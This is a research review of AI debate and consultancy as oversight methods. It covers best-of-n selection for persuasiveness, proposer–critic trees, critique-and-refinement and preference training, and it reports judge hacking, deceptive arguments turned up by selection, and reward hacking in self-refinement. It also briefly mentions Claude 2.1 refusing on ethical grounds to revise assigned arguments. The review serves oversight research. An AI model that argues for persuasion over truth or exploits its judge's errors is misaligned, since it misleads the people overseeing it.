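Suppose that optimization raises a consultant's win rate from 85% to 90% when it argues for the correct answer, and from 60% to 80% when it argues for the incorrect one. If it argues for each equally often, its overall win rate rises from 72.5% to 85%, while the judge's accuracy falls from 62.5% to 55%. Since the consultant can't win more than 100% of the time when it argues for the correct answer, the judge's accuracy can't exceed 150% minus the consultant's overall win rate. A consultant that wins 80% of the time therefore limits the judge to 70% accuracy, and one that always wins leaves the judge at 50%, which is no better than guessing. Debate has no such limit, because one debater wins whenever the other loses.

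The arithmetic gives only an upper limit, though. Accuracy fell because selection helped the incorrect consultants more than the correct ones. Khan and colleagues think this has to do with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers but left them poor at arguing for incorrect ones. Arguments for incorrect answers therefore had more room to improve, and sampling many drafts could turn up deceptive approaches.

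The same models had the same room for improvement in debates, so the opponent is the most likely reason the outcome differed. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the incorrect answer. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote that evidence.

It is unclear how generally more persuasive consultants make judges less accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, training made the consultants more persuasive, but their skill had no apparent relationship with the judge's accuracy. Greater persuasiveness in consultancy therefore didn't help judges in either experiment, and it measurably hurt them in only one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared the two formats outside QuALITY, with people judging claims about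 COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. This supports the preference for debate, but it doesn't test what happens as the arguers get stronger.

### Best-of-4 on nine tasks

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested best-of-n on a much wider range of questions, drawing 128 from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. These were QuALITY, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and hard science questions with an expert's explanation. Five others covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The ninth consisted of college-level questions with images.

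Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters. It wrote four versions of every argument, and another call to the same model chose the most persuasive one. The four judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

On tasks with a hidden article, debate with best-of-4 beat both consultancy and the unaided judge, except that Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did no better with debate than alone. On text tasks with nothing hidden, debate still beat consultancy, but only GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone, and only slightly. The difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not statistically significant, and the other two judges did better alone.

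Kenton and colleagues then repeated the debates with a single draft per argument. Accuracy hardly changed, and best-of-4 gave no consistent benefit on either kind of task. Because researchers use best-of-n as a less compute-intensive stand-in for training, the team called this "a mildly negative sign for debate as a training protocol".

Several differences from the earlier experiment could explain the result. One is the use of four drafts instead of 16, but this is probably not the main reason. In the tournament run by Khan and colleagues, Claude 2.1 with four drafts had a 60% win rate over its single-draft version, and GPT-4-Turbo gained little from going beyond four.

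The selection method is a more likely explanation. Kenton and colleagues had no access to their debater's log probabilities, so they couldn't score each draft separately. They also thought it more principled to compare the drafts with one another than with a placeholder, and they used the debater model as the selector because they expected it to be the best judge of arguments. The selector was therefore usually a different model from the judge, and Khan and colleagues had also found lower accuracy when the two differed. But one of the four judges was the same model as the selector, so a mismatch is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

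The drafts may also have all been about equally good, since Gemini 1.5 Pro was a strong model writing short arguments. And a somewhat better-written argument may not change the verdict on a mathematics problem that the judge can read for itself.

Kenton and colleagues also compared persuasiveness with accuracy, using five debaters, only one of which used best-of-4. On tasks with a hidden article, higher-rated debaters led to more accurate verdicts. On tasks without one, both the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy varied less. Arguing for the correct answer was usually an advantage, but it grew only slightly with rating on the hidden-article tasks and showed no clear trend on the others. So the correct side's growing advantage, which explained the rise in accuracy on QuALITY, may not extend far beyond that dataset.

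Two years later, Kenton and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics and found that debate improved on ordinary training with an AI judge, so the worry about training was too pessimistic for at least one domain.

### Objections and replications

Most of debate's benefit to the judge may come from the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4-Turbo, with n = 16, debate using only arguments, only quotations, or both. The judge did best with quotations alone, worse with both, and worst with arguments alone, so adding arguments to the quotations helped the wrong side.

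Kenton and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that results on QuALITY are good evidence about debate itself, and added that supervisors of very capable systems may have no equivalent of the quotation checker. The same evidence also suggests that some of the gain from best-of-n may come simply from discarding drafts that misquote the story. Khan and colleagues found that optimized debaters used more verified quotations, and their preference model was instructed to distrust unverified ones.

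Khan and colleagues accept that their results only cover debates with verifiable evidence, and expect useful forms of debate to depend on such evidence. They suggest that debaters could use simulators in mathematics and experimental data in physics. That is a reasonable plan, but a quoted passage cannot prove that a long chain of reasoning is sound. Their earlier attempts without hidden information had mostly failed. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate did worse than the best single-model method on nine of ten benchmarks, and Claude 2 gained nothing from judging debates between GPT-4 models. They blamed weak judges and thought the experiment worth repeating with better models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that weaker model judges still have this difficulty but people do not.

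Another objection is that the debaters' training may have handicapped the side arguing for the wrong answer. All the debaters were trained on human feedback that rewards honesty, among other things, which helps explain why they often conceded. A model trained without that reward might lie far better. Both Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this, but neither tested models trained only to be helpful.

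Best-of-n selection partly answers this. Drafts that concede get low scores, so selection should reduce the wrong side's handicap and help it catch up, but on QuALITY the correct side pulled further ahead. However, selection can't help if a model is reluctant in all 16 drafts.

The advantage might also go to the answer the model believes, rather than to the true one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* found that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held, although their arguments against their own beliefs were rated higher in quality in direct comparisons. On QuALITY, the answer a model believes is nearly always the true one, because a model that has read the story usually knows the answer. On a question the debater gets wrong, the same tendency would favour the false answer.

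The most important objection for best-of-n is that the choice of model had more influence than n, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge. A higher n could make up for only a small difference between models. Claude 2.1 with four drafts finished ahead of GPT-4-Turbo with one when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, but GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts still lost to Claude 2.1 with one. Much of the correlation between Elo and accuracy therefore reflects differences between models, and better models may help the judge for reasons unrelated to optimizing for persuasion, such as finding the right passage more often. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) likewise found that judge accuracy may improve with better models.

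Khan and colleagues still find that accuracy rises with win rate in a plot limited to best-of-n versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. But that plot also mixes two models. The cleanest test is to change only n, and Kenton and colleagues found no consistent effect when they did so.

The closest attempt to replicate the tournament left out the selection step, so a direct replication would still help. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran the original code on 40 questions with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and n = 1, which cost about $60. The judge answered 40% of questions correctly on its own and 82.5% after a debate. With so few questions, 82.5% can't be distinguished from the 76% that Khan and colleagues got with n = 16, but the result confirms that most of debate's benefit on QuALITY is present before any optimization. In consultancy, Fleming's judge was right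 97.5% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer and 32.5% when it argued for a wrong one. These average to 65%, although the write-up gives 57.5%.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) evolved debate strategies on QuALITY instead of choosing among drafts. The benefit named in its title concerns how well the strategies generalize, and the paper did not test the effect of n.

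## Best-of-n on both sides of a debate

In the tournament by Khan and colleagues, selection couldn't take the opponent's reply into account. Proposer–critic debates can avoid this limitation because the players take turns, so the experimenter can sample real critiques of every solution and keep the solutions that hold up best.

How strongly the critic is optimized still matters. A proposer that optimizes against a fixed critic only has to beat that critic's typical objections, so it may settle on a wrong solution whose flaw the critic seldom finds. If the critic optimizes too, the solution has to survive the most damaging objections the critic can produce, though these aren't always true. This is closer to the game Irving and colleagues had in mind in 2018, but it takes far more compute.

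### Searching a tree of solutions and critiques

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment measured how much each side's optimization contributes. For each problem, they built a tree of possible debates and worked backwards from the end.

1. The proposer writes N solutions. The critic writes M critiques of each solution, and the proposer writes R rebuttals to each critique. With N = M = 50 and R = 20, this makes 50,000 complete debates per problem, at a cost of about $500.
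2. The judge reads every debate and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
3. For each critique, the proposer favours the rebuttals with the highest scores. The expected score under that choice becomes the critique's value.
4. For each solution, the critic favours the critiques with the lowest values, and the expected result becomes the solution's value.
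5. The proposer favours the solutions with the highest values.

The order matters because a critique that looks strong may be easy to rebut, and the critic should account for that before choosing it. Without rebuttals, step 3 is skipped and the judge scores each pair of solution and critique.

"Favours" has an exact meaning here. Suppose a player has N candidates, ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), draws n of them at random with replacement, and keeps the best. The chance that none of the draws ranks above r is (r/N)ⁿ. Subtracting the chance that they all rank below r gives the probability of selecting the candidate of rank r:

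(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With N = 50 and n = 10, the probability of selecting the top candidate is 1 − (49/50)¹⁰, or about 18%. The top five together have a 65% chance, while a candidate in the middle of the ranking has about 0.03%. With n = 1, every candidate has a 2% chance, so the player isn't optimizing. The same formula applies to the critic, with the ranking reversed and m draws instead of n.

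With the formula, the experimenter can vary n and m separately after generating the tree, without calling the debaters again. Proposer accuracy is the total probability of selecting a correct solution.

An invented example shows how the critic's effort can change the outcome. The proposer writes two programs, one with a bug, and the critic writes three critiques of each. The numbers are the judge's scores for the proposer.

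| Program | Scores after each critique | Random critique | Best-of-2 critic | Harshest critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a bug | 0.90, 0.85, 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Correct | 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

With a random critique, the buggy program scores slightly higher than the correct one because only one critique in three finds the bug. A critic that chooses the better of two sampled critiques finds it often enough to put the correct program ahead. But if the judge also believed a false critique of the correct program and gave that program 0.05 instead of 0.50, picking the harshest critique would put the buggy program ahead again. Optimizing the critic helps only if the strongest objections to wrong solutions lower their scores more than the strongest objections to correct solutions lower theirs.

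### Adding a critic and a rebuttal

Arcadia Alignment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and, for its main results, the weaker open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B as the judge. The 28 problems were competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and mathematical theorems from miniF2F. ARC-AGI-1 is an older set of puzzles like those in the tests by Elasky and colleagues, and the miniF2F theorems have to be proved in Lean, a formal language in which software can check the proof. The team chose problems that Sonnet had solved in one to four of eight attempts, so the pool was likely to contain both right and wrong solutions.

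With no critic, the proposer chose the solutions that the judge scored highest. On ARC-AGI-1, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points as n increased. On LiveCodeBench, increasing n raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. This is judge hacking, in which a player wins more often by exploiting the judge's errors.

Adding a critic with m = 1 removed this effect on LiveCodeBench, where the win rate fell and accuracy rose. The critic also reduced judge hacking on miniF2F. It was instructed to attack every solution, even correct ones, and never concede, but its critiques were still informative enough, on average, to improve the ranking of the solutions.

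Rebuttals raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 but lowered it on miniF2F, where the proposer's win rate rose sharply. This may be because false rebuttals are hard to catch in Lean. If a proposer insists that a lemma exists in the library and has the right form, the judge has no software to check the claim. Arcadia Alignment didn't test this explanation.

Rebuttals helped on code in Arcadia Alignment's experiment, but Elasky and colleagues found no measurable gain from them. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with the proposer, so a correct solution might face no objection. Arcadia Alignment's critic attacked every correct solution, which gave rebuttals more to correct. Arcadia Alignment also used rebuttals when choosing among 50 answers, while Elasky and colleagues measured verdicts on finished answers.

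Debate also lets the models write more text while working on a problem, and that alone could explain the gains. To test this, Arcadia Alignment generated new solutions with a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal. This improved the solutions on all three tasks, but on two of them accuracy still fell when the proposer optimized against the judge alone. Debate beat the longer thinking budget on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 but did worse than it on miniF2F.

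The control matches the length of a single debate, but the tree uses 50 critiques of every solution and up to 20 rebuttals to each critique. The control therefore shows that one longer attempt would not have done as well, but some other use of the whole tree's compute might have.

Results were qualitatively similar when Arcadia Alignment used GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemma4-12b as judges. It then repeated the comparison on 30 randomly selected problems that Sonnet solved sometimes but not always. The trends were much the same, except that rebuttals helped more on ARC-AGI-1.

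### Optimizing the critic made little difference

The most surprising result is that strengthening the critic by raising m from 1 to 10 made almost no difference to proposer accuracy on any of the three tasks. Optimizing the rebuttals also added little. On LiveCodeBench without rebuttals, the effect of optimizing the critic was noisy or negative. With rebuttals, it looked mildly positive when the proposer was also heavily optimized, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell whether the gain was real.

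The critic's skill may still matter. A small increase in m barely changes how the solutions rank. A large increase should have the most effect, but it also makes the estimate of each solution's value noisier, because the value then depends on a few extreme critiques. Arcadia Alignment accepts that its experiment can't show whether optimizing the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

The problems may also have been too easy for a stronger critic to make a difference. On two of the three tasks, an optimized proposer that made rebuttals against an ordinary critic was already close to the highest possible accuracy. Arcadia Alignment suggests looking for problems on which a fixed critic eventually fails, because a proposer that has learned to beat ordinary critiques would give an optimized critic something to correct. Training may provide such cases, since a frozen critic did no better than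 no critic in preliminary reinforcement-learning runs by Kenton and colleagues.

### Averaging critiques or picking the harshest

In the comparison between m = 1 and m = 10, the critic with m = 1 isn't optimizing. The procedure still uses all 50 critiques of a solution, averaging the judge's scores with equal weight.

Extra critiques could help either by giving more judge scores to average or by widening the search for the harshest critique. A follow-up comment on the Arcadia Alignment post separated these two effects. Averaging had a large effect, while searching added very little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals.

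Averaging helps because a judge's response to any one critique is partly random. If the scores for a solution have a standard deviation of 0.3 across critiques, the average of 50 independent scores has a standard error of about 0.04. A correct solution that loses to one misleading critique can still have a high average, but if the harshest critique is selected instead, the misleading one can determine the score.

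So part of the gain from "adding a critic" comes from consulting the judge 50 times about each solution, with a different set of objections each time. An ordinary debate with one critique per solution wouldn't get this benefit. The size of the effect surprised the commenter, because earlier work had suggested that elaborate ways of combining answers do no better than a majority vote, whereas this debate-like averaging did about 20 points better.

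Critiques helped the judge more than extra reasoning did, probably because the critiques came from a stronger model. In a separate test on LiveCodeBench, Arcadia Alignment let the Qwen judge reason before answering and sampled it eight times per transcript. This improved accuracy when there was no critic but otherwise changed little.

### Two programs, two kinds of critique

The averages also hide differences between problems. Optimizing the critic improved accuracy on five of the ten LiveCodeBench problems. Arcadia Alignment found that the stronger critiques there were better at producing a numerical counterexample, an input for which the program gives the wrong output. Finding one was just within Sonnet's ability, so some critiques succeeded and others failed.

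In one of these problems, a piece moves at random through a network with N arms of length M, and the program has to calculate the average number of steps needed to visit every point. The proposer guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1) because it gave the right answer, 20, for the one example in the problem. A weak critic tried N = 2 and M = 1, calculated an answer of 6, and concluded that the formula had matched again by accident. The judge still gave the proposer a score of 0.59. A stronger critique used the same case but put the correct answer at 4 instead of 6, and the proposer's score fell to 0.

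The formula is wrong, but so is the number in the stronger critique. With two arms of length 1, the piece reaches one end in a single step and then needs four more on average to reach the other, so the answer is 5. The judge reached the right verdict because of a miscalculated counterexample. Selection had found a more decisive critique that still contained an error, and a judge that doesn't check the arithmetic could be persuaded just as easily to reject a correct program.

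On another problem, optimizing the critic reduced accuracy. The program had to find the cheapest combination of machines for a production line, and the proposer used a search method that can miss the cheapest one. The critic suspected this but couldn't construct an input on which it happened. Even in its strongest critique, the critic worked through two examples, admitted that the program handled both correctly, and then claimed that a larger case could go wrong. Because none of the sampled critiques contained a real counterexample, selecting from more of them could only favour critiques that were more persuasive for other reasons.

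These cases fit the rule from Elasky and colleagues that the critic must be better than the judge at checking answers. Best-of-n can make a critic use its ability more consistently, but it can't supply a counterexample the model can never find.

The critic's task was also unnecessarily hard. Arcadia Alignment turned off hidden reasoning to save money, so the critic had to look for flaws as it wrote. It often raised several objections and rejected them as mistaken before reaching a valid one, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust it. A critic that could reason privately might present only the valid objection, and optimizing such a critic might have a different effect.

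The judge was also restricted to giving its verdict in a single token, whereas developers would probably let it reason in real training. The LiveCodeBench test with a reasoning judge is reassuring, but it covers only one task. Ten programming problems is also a very small sample, and the team didn't study whether different debater prompts would change the results.

### Varying the pressure in a game with images

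When language models play the game, it is hard to tell whether a critic failed because the game was flawed or because the model played badly. In 2026, researchers avoided this problem by using search programs that could calculate the best move exactly. The programs played a modified version of the image game of Irving and colleagues, in which each image was divided into 36 cells and the judge, a small image classifier, saw only four of them.

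In consultancy, one player names what the image shows and picks all four cells to support its answer. In debate, that player also names an answer, but takes turns picking cells with an opponent, which chooses cells that make the answer look wrong. The main measure was how often the first player's answer was correct, which corresponds to proposer accuracy.

The researchers controlled the players' strength with quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks its options by value and picks at random from the top fraction q. With 100 options and q = 0.1, each of the ten best has a 10% chance. If q is 1, the player picks at random from all the options, and as q shrinks, it approaches perfect play.

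A quantilizer is attractive because it limits how much the player can favour any one option. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it would be under random choice, so a rare trick that fools the judge stays fairly rare. Best-of-n has a similar limit, because no candidate becomes more than n times as likely. However, best-of-n is more likely to pick higher-ranked options, while a quantilizer treats all the options above its cutoff equally.

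Only the choice of cells was random; the first player always named the answer with the highest expected score. When the cells were completely random, it found this answer by averaging the judge's response over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. The judge therefore acted as an ensemble, a classifier that combines many separate predictions. On handwritten digits, the judge was right 60.6% of the time with one random set of cells and 93.5% as an ensemble.

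The table compares the ensemble with perfect play under the same judge, which the researchers had trained on random cells and then frozen. Each debate has four turns, with one cell per turn. "Whitened" images have been transformed to remove the simplest statistical differences between categories. The last column is for a classifier that sees the whole image.

| Images | Ensemble | Consultancy | Debate | Whole image |
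|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| Digits, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| Clothing, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| Objects and animals | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| Objects and animals, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

As the consultant grew stronger, it found more sets of cells that fooled the judge, and its answers became less accurate on all six image sets. Debate largely prevented this decline but barely beat the ensemble, even at the best setting of q for two equally strong players. The largest gain over the ensemble was 2.9 points, and the gain was less than one point on four of the six image sets.

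Strengthening only the opponent made the first player's answers slightly more accurate on all six image sets in two-turn debates and on five in four-turn debates. The judge's accuracy fell, however, because more of the cells it saw had been chosen to mislead it. An experiment that reported only judge accuracy would therefore make the stronger opponent look harmful.

The researchers concluded that the opponent was mostly keeping the first player away from the rare sets of cells that fool the judge. A further test supports this. When they trained the judge on the cells the players chose and also told it the players' answers, consultancy became harder to exploit. With this judge, no version of debate led consultancy by more than 0.8 points on the ordinary digits or the whitened clothing images.

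Averaging the judge over many views of a problem was therefore hard to beat both here and in Arcadia Alignment's experiment. But the image game probably exaggerates how well averaging works, because random parts of a picture usually give some clue to what it shows. Random lines from a novel would rarely answer a question about the plot. The game also leaves out much of what makes language debates difficult, since players can choose misleading cells but can't invent cells or explain them to the judge.

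## Critique-and-refinement: revising an argument before it is submitted

In critique-and-refinement, a critic comments on a debater's draft, and the debater rewrites the draft before submitting it. This critic helps the debater, and the judge never sees its comments. In a proposer–critic debate, by contrast, the critic tries to persuade the judge that the proposer is wrong.

A public critic shows the judge any flaw it finds. Elasky and colleagues suggest a form of oversight based on this that needs few resources, in which the judge reads an answer and one independent critique and then decides. A private critic instead helps the debater repair the flaw or hide it. Khan and colleagues' prompts required the critic to tell the debater to replace any quotation that accidentally supported the other side. This is ordinary editing if the debater is defending the correct answer, but if the answer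 is wrong, the edit may remove the quotation that would have exposed the error. The judge then depends on the opponent to bring it up.

### Drafting, criticizing and rewriting

Suppose that in an invented story, a ship's engineer called Ines refuses to send a distress call. One debater has to argue that she wants to keep rescuers away from the cargo, and its opponent that she thinks the radio is broken. The first debater's draft is:

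> Ines is hiding something. She tells the captain, "We don't need anyone poking around down here." Only a person with a secret would say that.

The software checks the quotation, which matches the story. A critic that has read the story then writes several critiques, say eight. Khan and colleagues limited each one to two points and 150 words. One of the eight is:

> The quotation doesn't mention the cargo, and the argument leaves out the radio. Use the passage where Ines tests it: "The set hummed in her hands, as good as new."

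A preference model that has not read the story sees the debate so far and one critique at a time. It answers Y or N to whether the critique would help this debater, and the score is the log probability of Y. If the critique above gets 96% and the other seven get less, the debater sees only that one. It then writes:

> Ines knows that the radio works: "The set hummed in her hands, as good as new." She could call for help and chooses not to, because rescuers would find the cargo. As she tells the captain, "We don't need anyone poking around down here."

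The new version is stronger because it rules out the opponent's answer, but it still has no quotation about the cargo. Khan and colleagues allowed such omissions. They told debaters to use only the most valuable suggestions, to ignore any that would weaken their case, and not to mention the critique. Debaters arguing for the wrong answer were more likely to mention it anyway, so the software rejected revisions that contained the word "critique".

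### What the preference model selects

In this basic version, the preference model selects a critique, and no model scores the revised argument before the judge reads it. The procedure therefore optimizes how helpful the critique looks, which is only indirectly related to how persuasive the revision will be.

A critique can easily score well even if it misquotes the story. The preference model's prompt described critiques as more helpful if they suggested a better quotation, but the model didn't have the story to check the quotation against. If the invented story has "buzzed" where the critic wrote "hummed", the critique can still get 96%. A debater that copies the mistake then submits its best evidence marked as unverified. The debater has the story and may notice the mistake, but Khan and colleagues listed misquotation by critics as a problem they had yet to solve.

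Adding best-of-n makes the choice of argument depend on the judge's preferences again. With best-of-4 and eight critiques, the debater writes four drafts and the judge's preference model picks the most persuasive. The critic writes eight critiques of that draft, and the debater writes four revisions in response to the most helpful one. The judge's preference model then picks the most persuasive revision.

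The debater makes its final choice only among the revisions, though. If the original draft scored 93% and the four revisions score 70%, 78%, 85% and 90%, the debater submits the one that scored 90%. Including the draft in the final comparison would ensure that the submitted argument never has a lower preference model score than the draft. This would require no extra scoring, since the draft already has a score.

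Critique-and-refinement also made debaters concede more often. A critic can ask for evidence that doesn't exist, especially from a debater defending the wrong answer, and the debater may then concede. Khan and colleagues reduced this by repeating the assigned answer in the revision prompt, forbidding concessions, and telling critics to suggest a strategy that needed no quotations when the story offered none. But small changes to the consultancy prompts still sometimes produced concessions on another 2% to 3% of questions. Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to revise an argument, and the software then submitted the original draft.

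### Longer revisions

The early win rates of revised arguments were hard to interpret because the revisions were much longer than the originals. This was partly because debaters given a critique with five points acted on all of them and ignored the word limit, so Khan and colleagues cut the number of points to two. The limit of 70 to 150 words per argument made the comparison much fairer, but revised arguments still tended to be longer within that range, so length could explain some of the remaining benefit.

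### Comparison with best-of-n

Five of the 20 debaters in the tournament used critiques. Khan and colleagues measured compute by the number of calls to the debater and the critic. For these five, that number is twice the best-of value plus the number of critiques. Best-of-4 with eight critiques takes 2 × 4 + 8 = 16 calls per argument, the same as best-of-16. A single draft takes 4 calls with two critiques and 18 with sixteen.

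The table gives the first debater's win rate with each judge.

| Match | Calls per argument | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, 2 critiques against single draft | 4 against 1 | 54.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 16 critiques against single draft | 18 against 1 | 50.4% | 50.6% | 54.1% |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 against 2 critiques | 4 against 4 | 58.7% | 56.9% | 49.7% |
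| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 against 16 critiques | 4 against 18 | 57.0% | 54.7% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-4 against 16 critiques | 4 against 18 | 56.6% | 55.7% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-8 against best-of-4 with 8 critiques | 8 against 16 | 57.3% | 53.6% | 50.2% |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-8 against best-of-4 with 8 critiques | 8 against 16 | 50.9% | 47.0% | 44.0% |

Critique-and-refinement did only slightly better than a single draft. With GPT-4-Turbo as debater, using 18 calls made practically no difference under two of the three judges. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, best-of-4 beat refinement with sixteen critiques for both debater models, using less than a quarter of the calls.

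Khan and colleagues concluded that combining best-of-n with critique-and-refinement was competitive but less effective than using the same number of calls on best-of-n alone. No model's best-of-16 version debated the same model's combined version, so this conclusion rests on comparing the versions' ratings. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, GPT-4-Turbo's best-of-16 version finished second, its best-of-4 version fifth and its combined version eighth. Claude 2.1's best-of-16 version finished fourth and its combined version seventh.

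Best-of-n was clearly better when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, but its advantage with other judges is less certain. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo both ranked the Claude debater's combined version above its best-of-16 version, although they agreed that best-of-16 was better for the GPT-4-Turbo debater. Khan and colleagues suspect that the judges differed because GPT-4-Turbo was also the preference model, which favours best-of-n when GPT-4-Turbo is the judge. The longer revisions may also have appealed to the other judges, and the tournament can't separate these explanations.

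Khan and colleagues attribute the overall result to the fact that writing a useful critique is harder than recognizing a good argument. The combined method also uses half of its calls for critiques, which leaves fewer arguments to choose from. To match best-of-16, one round of critique has to raise the best of four drafts from about the 80th percentile of the model's output to the 94th.

Some signs suggested that the critiques worked as intended. As with best-of-n, debaters that used them included more verified quotations, and greater persuasiveness was associated with higher judge accuracy in debate and lower accuracy in consultancy. Khan and colleagues also used critique-and-refinement in some smaller experiments with human judges, but they didn't isolate its effect there.

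### How well models revise other kinds of text

The direct evidence on debaters comes mainly from this one tournament, held in December 2023 with models that are now long out of date. Later debating systems include a revision step. In *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024), a reviewer checks each speech for missing evidence and self-contradiction and asks the writer for changes. The system in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) revises speeches using a simulated audience's comments on, for example, clarity and engagement. Both systems were designed for competitive debating, where there is usually no correct answer to check the judge's decision against, so they provide little evidence on whether revision helps a judge find the truth.

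Self-revision in general has been studied more extensively, with mixed results from the start. In 2023, Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which one model writes an answer, comments on it and rewrites it. Khan and colleagues' procedure with a single critique amounts to one round of this. According to *Beyond Output Critique* (2026), Self-Refine brought large gains on tasks assessed by preference, such as writing dialogue, but almost none in mathematics, where GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%. Huang and colleagues likewise found in 2023 that models often failed to improve their reasoning consistently without good external feedback.

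Debate is closer to the preference tasks, since the judge's opinion decides the outcome. But a text that the judge rates higher isn't always better. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had a model revise 23 college application essays five times each, with the same model acting as both author and judge. Human readers rated every version without seeing its history. When GPT-3.5 played both roles, its scores as judge rose well above the human ratings and stayed high, even as the human ratings fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both the model and the human readers. The score inflation was weaker with GPT-4.

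GPT-3.5's scores were close to the human ones when it saw each essay without the earlier drafts. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. An experimenter who revises arguments repeatedly should therefore score each version in a fresh context, without the drafts and critiques that led to it. This matters less in Khan and colleagues' procedure, which revises each argument only once and shows the judge only the final text. However, a fresh context doesn't remove biases that the judge has on a first reading.

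Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were still poor at revising without guidance in 2025. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten items on average, and a model's score was the percentage of its answers that satisfied every item. Over five turns without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5% to 31.3%, GPT-5 from 27.5% to 29.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 8.1% to 7.9%.

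The models had much less trouble making corrections once they knew what was wrong. When Lee and colleagues told them which items they had missed, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 94.7% and Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. Showing Gemini the checklist without saying which items it had missed raised its final score to 75.8%. When models received feedback on only half of the items, they fixed those but continued to struggle with the rest.

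This supports using a separate critic, and suggests that the quality of its advice matters more than the debater's ability to follow it. But the near-perfect scores exaggerate what a critic could achieve, because the feedback came from the same checklist that determined the grade, whereas a debater's critic has to guess what the judge will find convincing. Asking the judge model to explain its doubts about a draft might get closer to the guided condition, although it would also tell the debater more about how to exploit that judge.

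Results also varied by field. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0 by revising their answers without feedback, while GPT-5 did poorly in law and better in mathematics. Many of the law problems were bar-exam essays, which resemble debate speeches more than mathematics problems do, so the averages may somewhat understate how well this kind of revision would work for debaters.

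Further rounds of revision can also make answers worse. After its first answer, DeepSeek-R1 used about 70% fewer reasoning tokens and mostly confirmed that the answer was consistent. Between its second and third versions, 19.1% of responses went from correct to incorrect, and only 8.1% went from incorrect to correct. This is another reason to keep the original draft available when choosing what to submit.

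Developers can also train models to revise. *ThinkTwice* (2026) describes a method that alternates between two kinds of training step. The model first learns from several attempts at each problem in a batch, then receives one of those attempts at random and learns from trying to improve it. To train debaters this way, developers would score the revised arguments, not only the critiques that prompted them.

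## Preference training on self-play debates

Best-of-n discards every draft but one. Preference training also uses the losing drafts, by training the model on pairs of better and worse speeches written for the same turn. The trained model should then write something like the better speech on its first attempt.

The main experiment of this kind is reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, to debate QuALITY questions before a GPT-4-Turbo judge that couldn't read the stories. An earlier attempt, Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used reinforcement learning, and Arnesen et al. interpret its results as showing no significant increase in judge accuracy.

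### Learning to debate by imitation

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example texts by making each next token of the example more likely. *NYU Debate Training Update* (samarnesen, 2024), a post on the project's first results, reports that without it, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B often ran out of tokens before reaching their main argument and picked up the habits of high-school debaters, such as saying "Good morning, judge". Fine-tuning on just 102 transcripts of debates between people made the models briefer, more combative and better at using evidence. It also taught them slang, which became rarer when the team added transcripts from GPT-4-Turbo.

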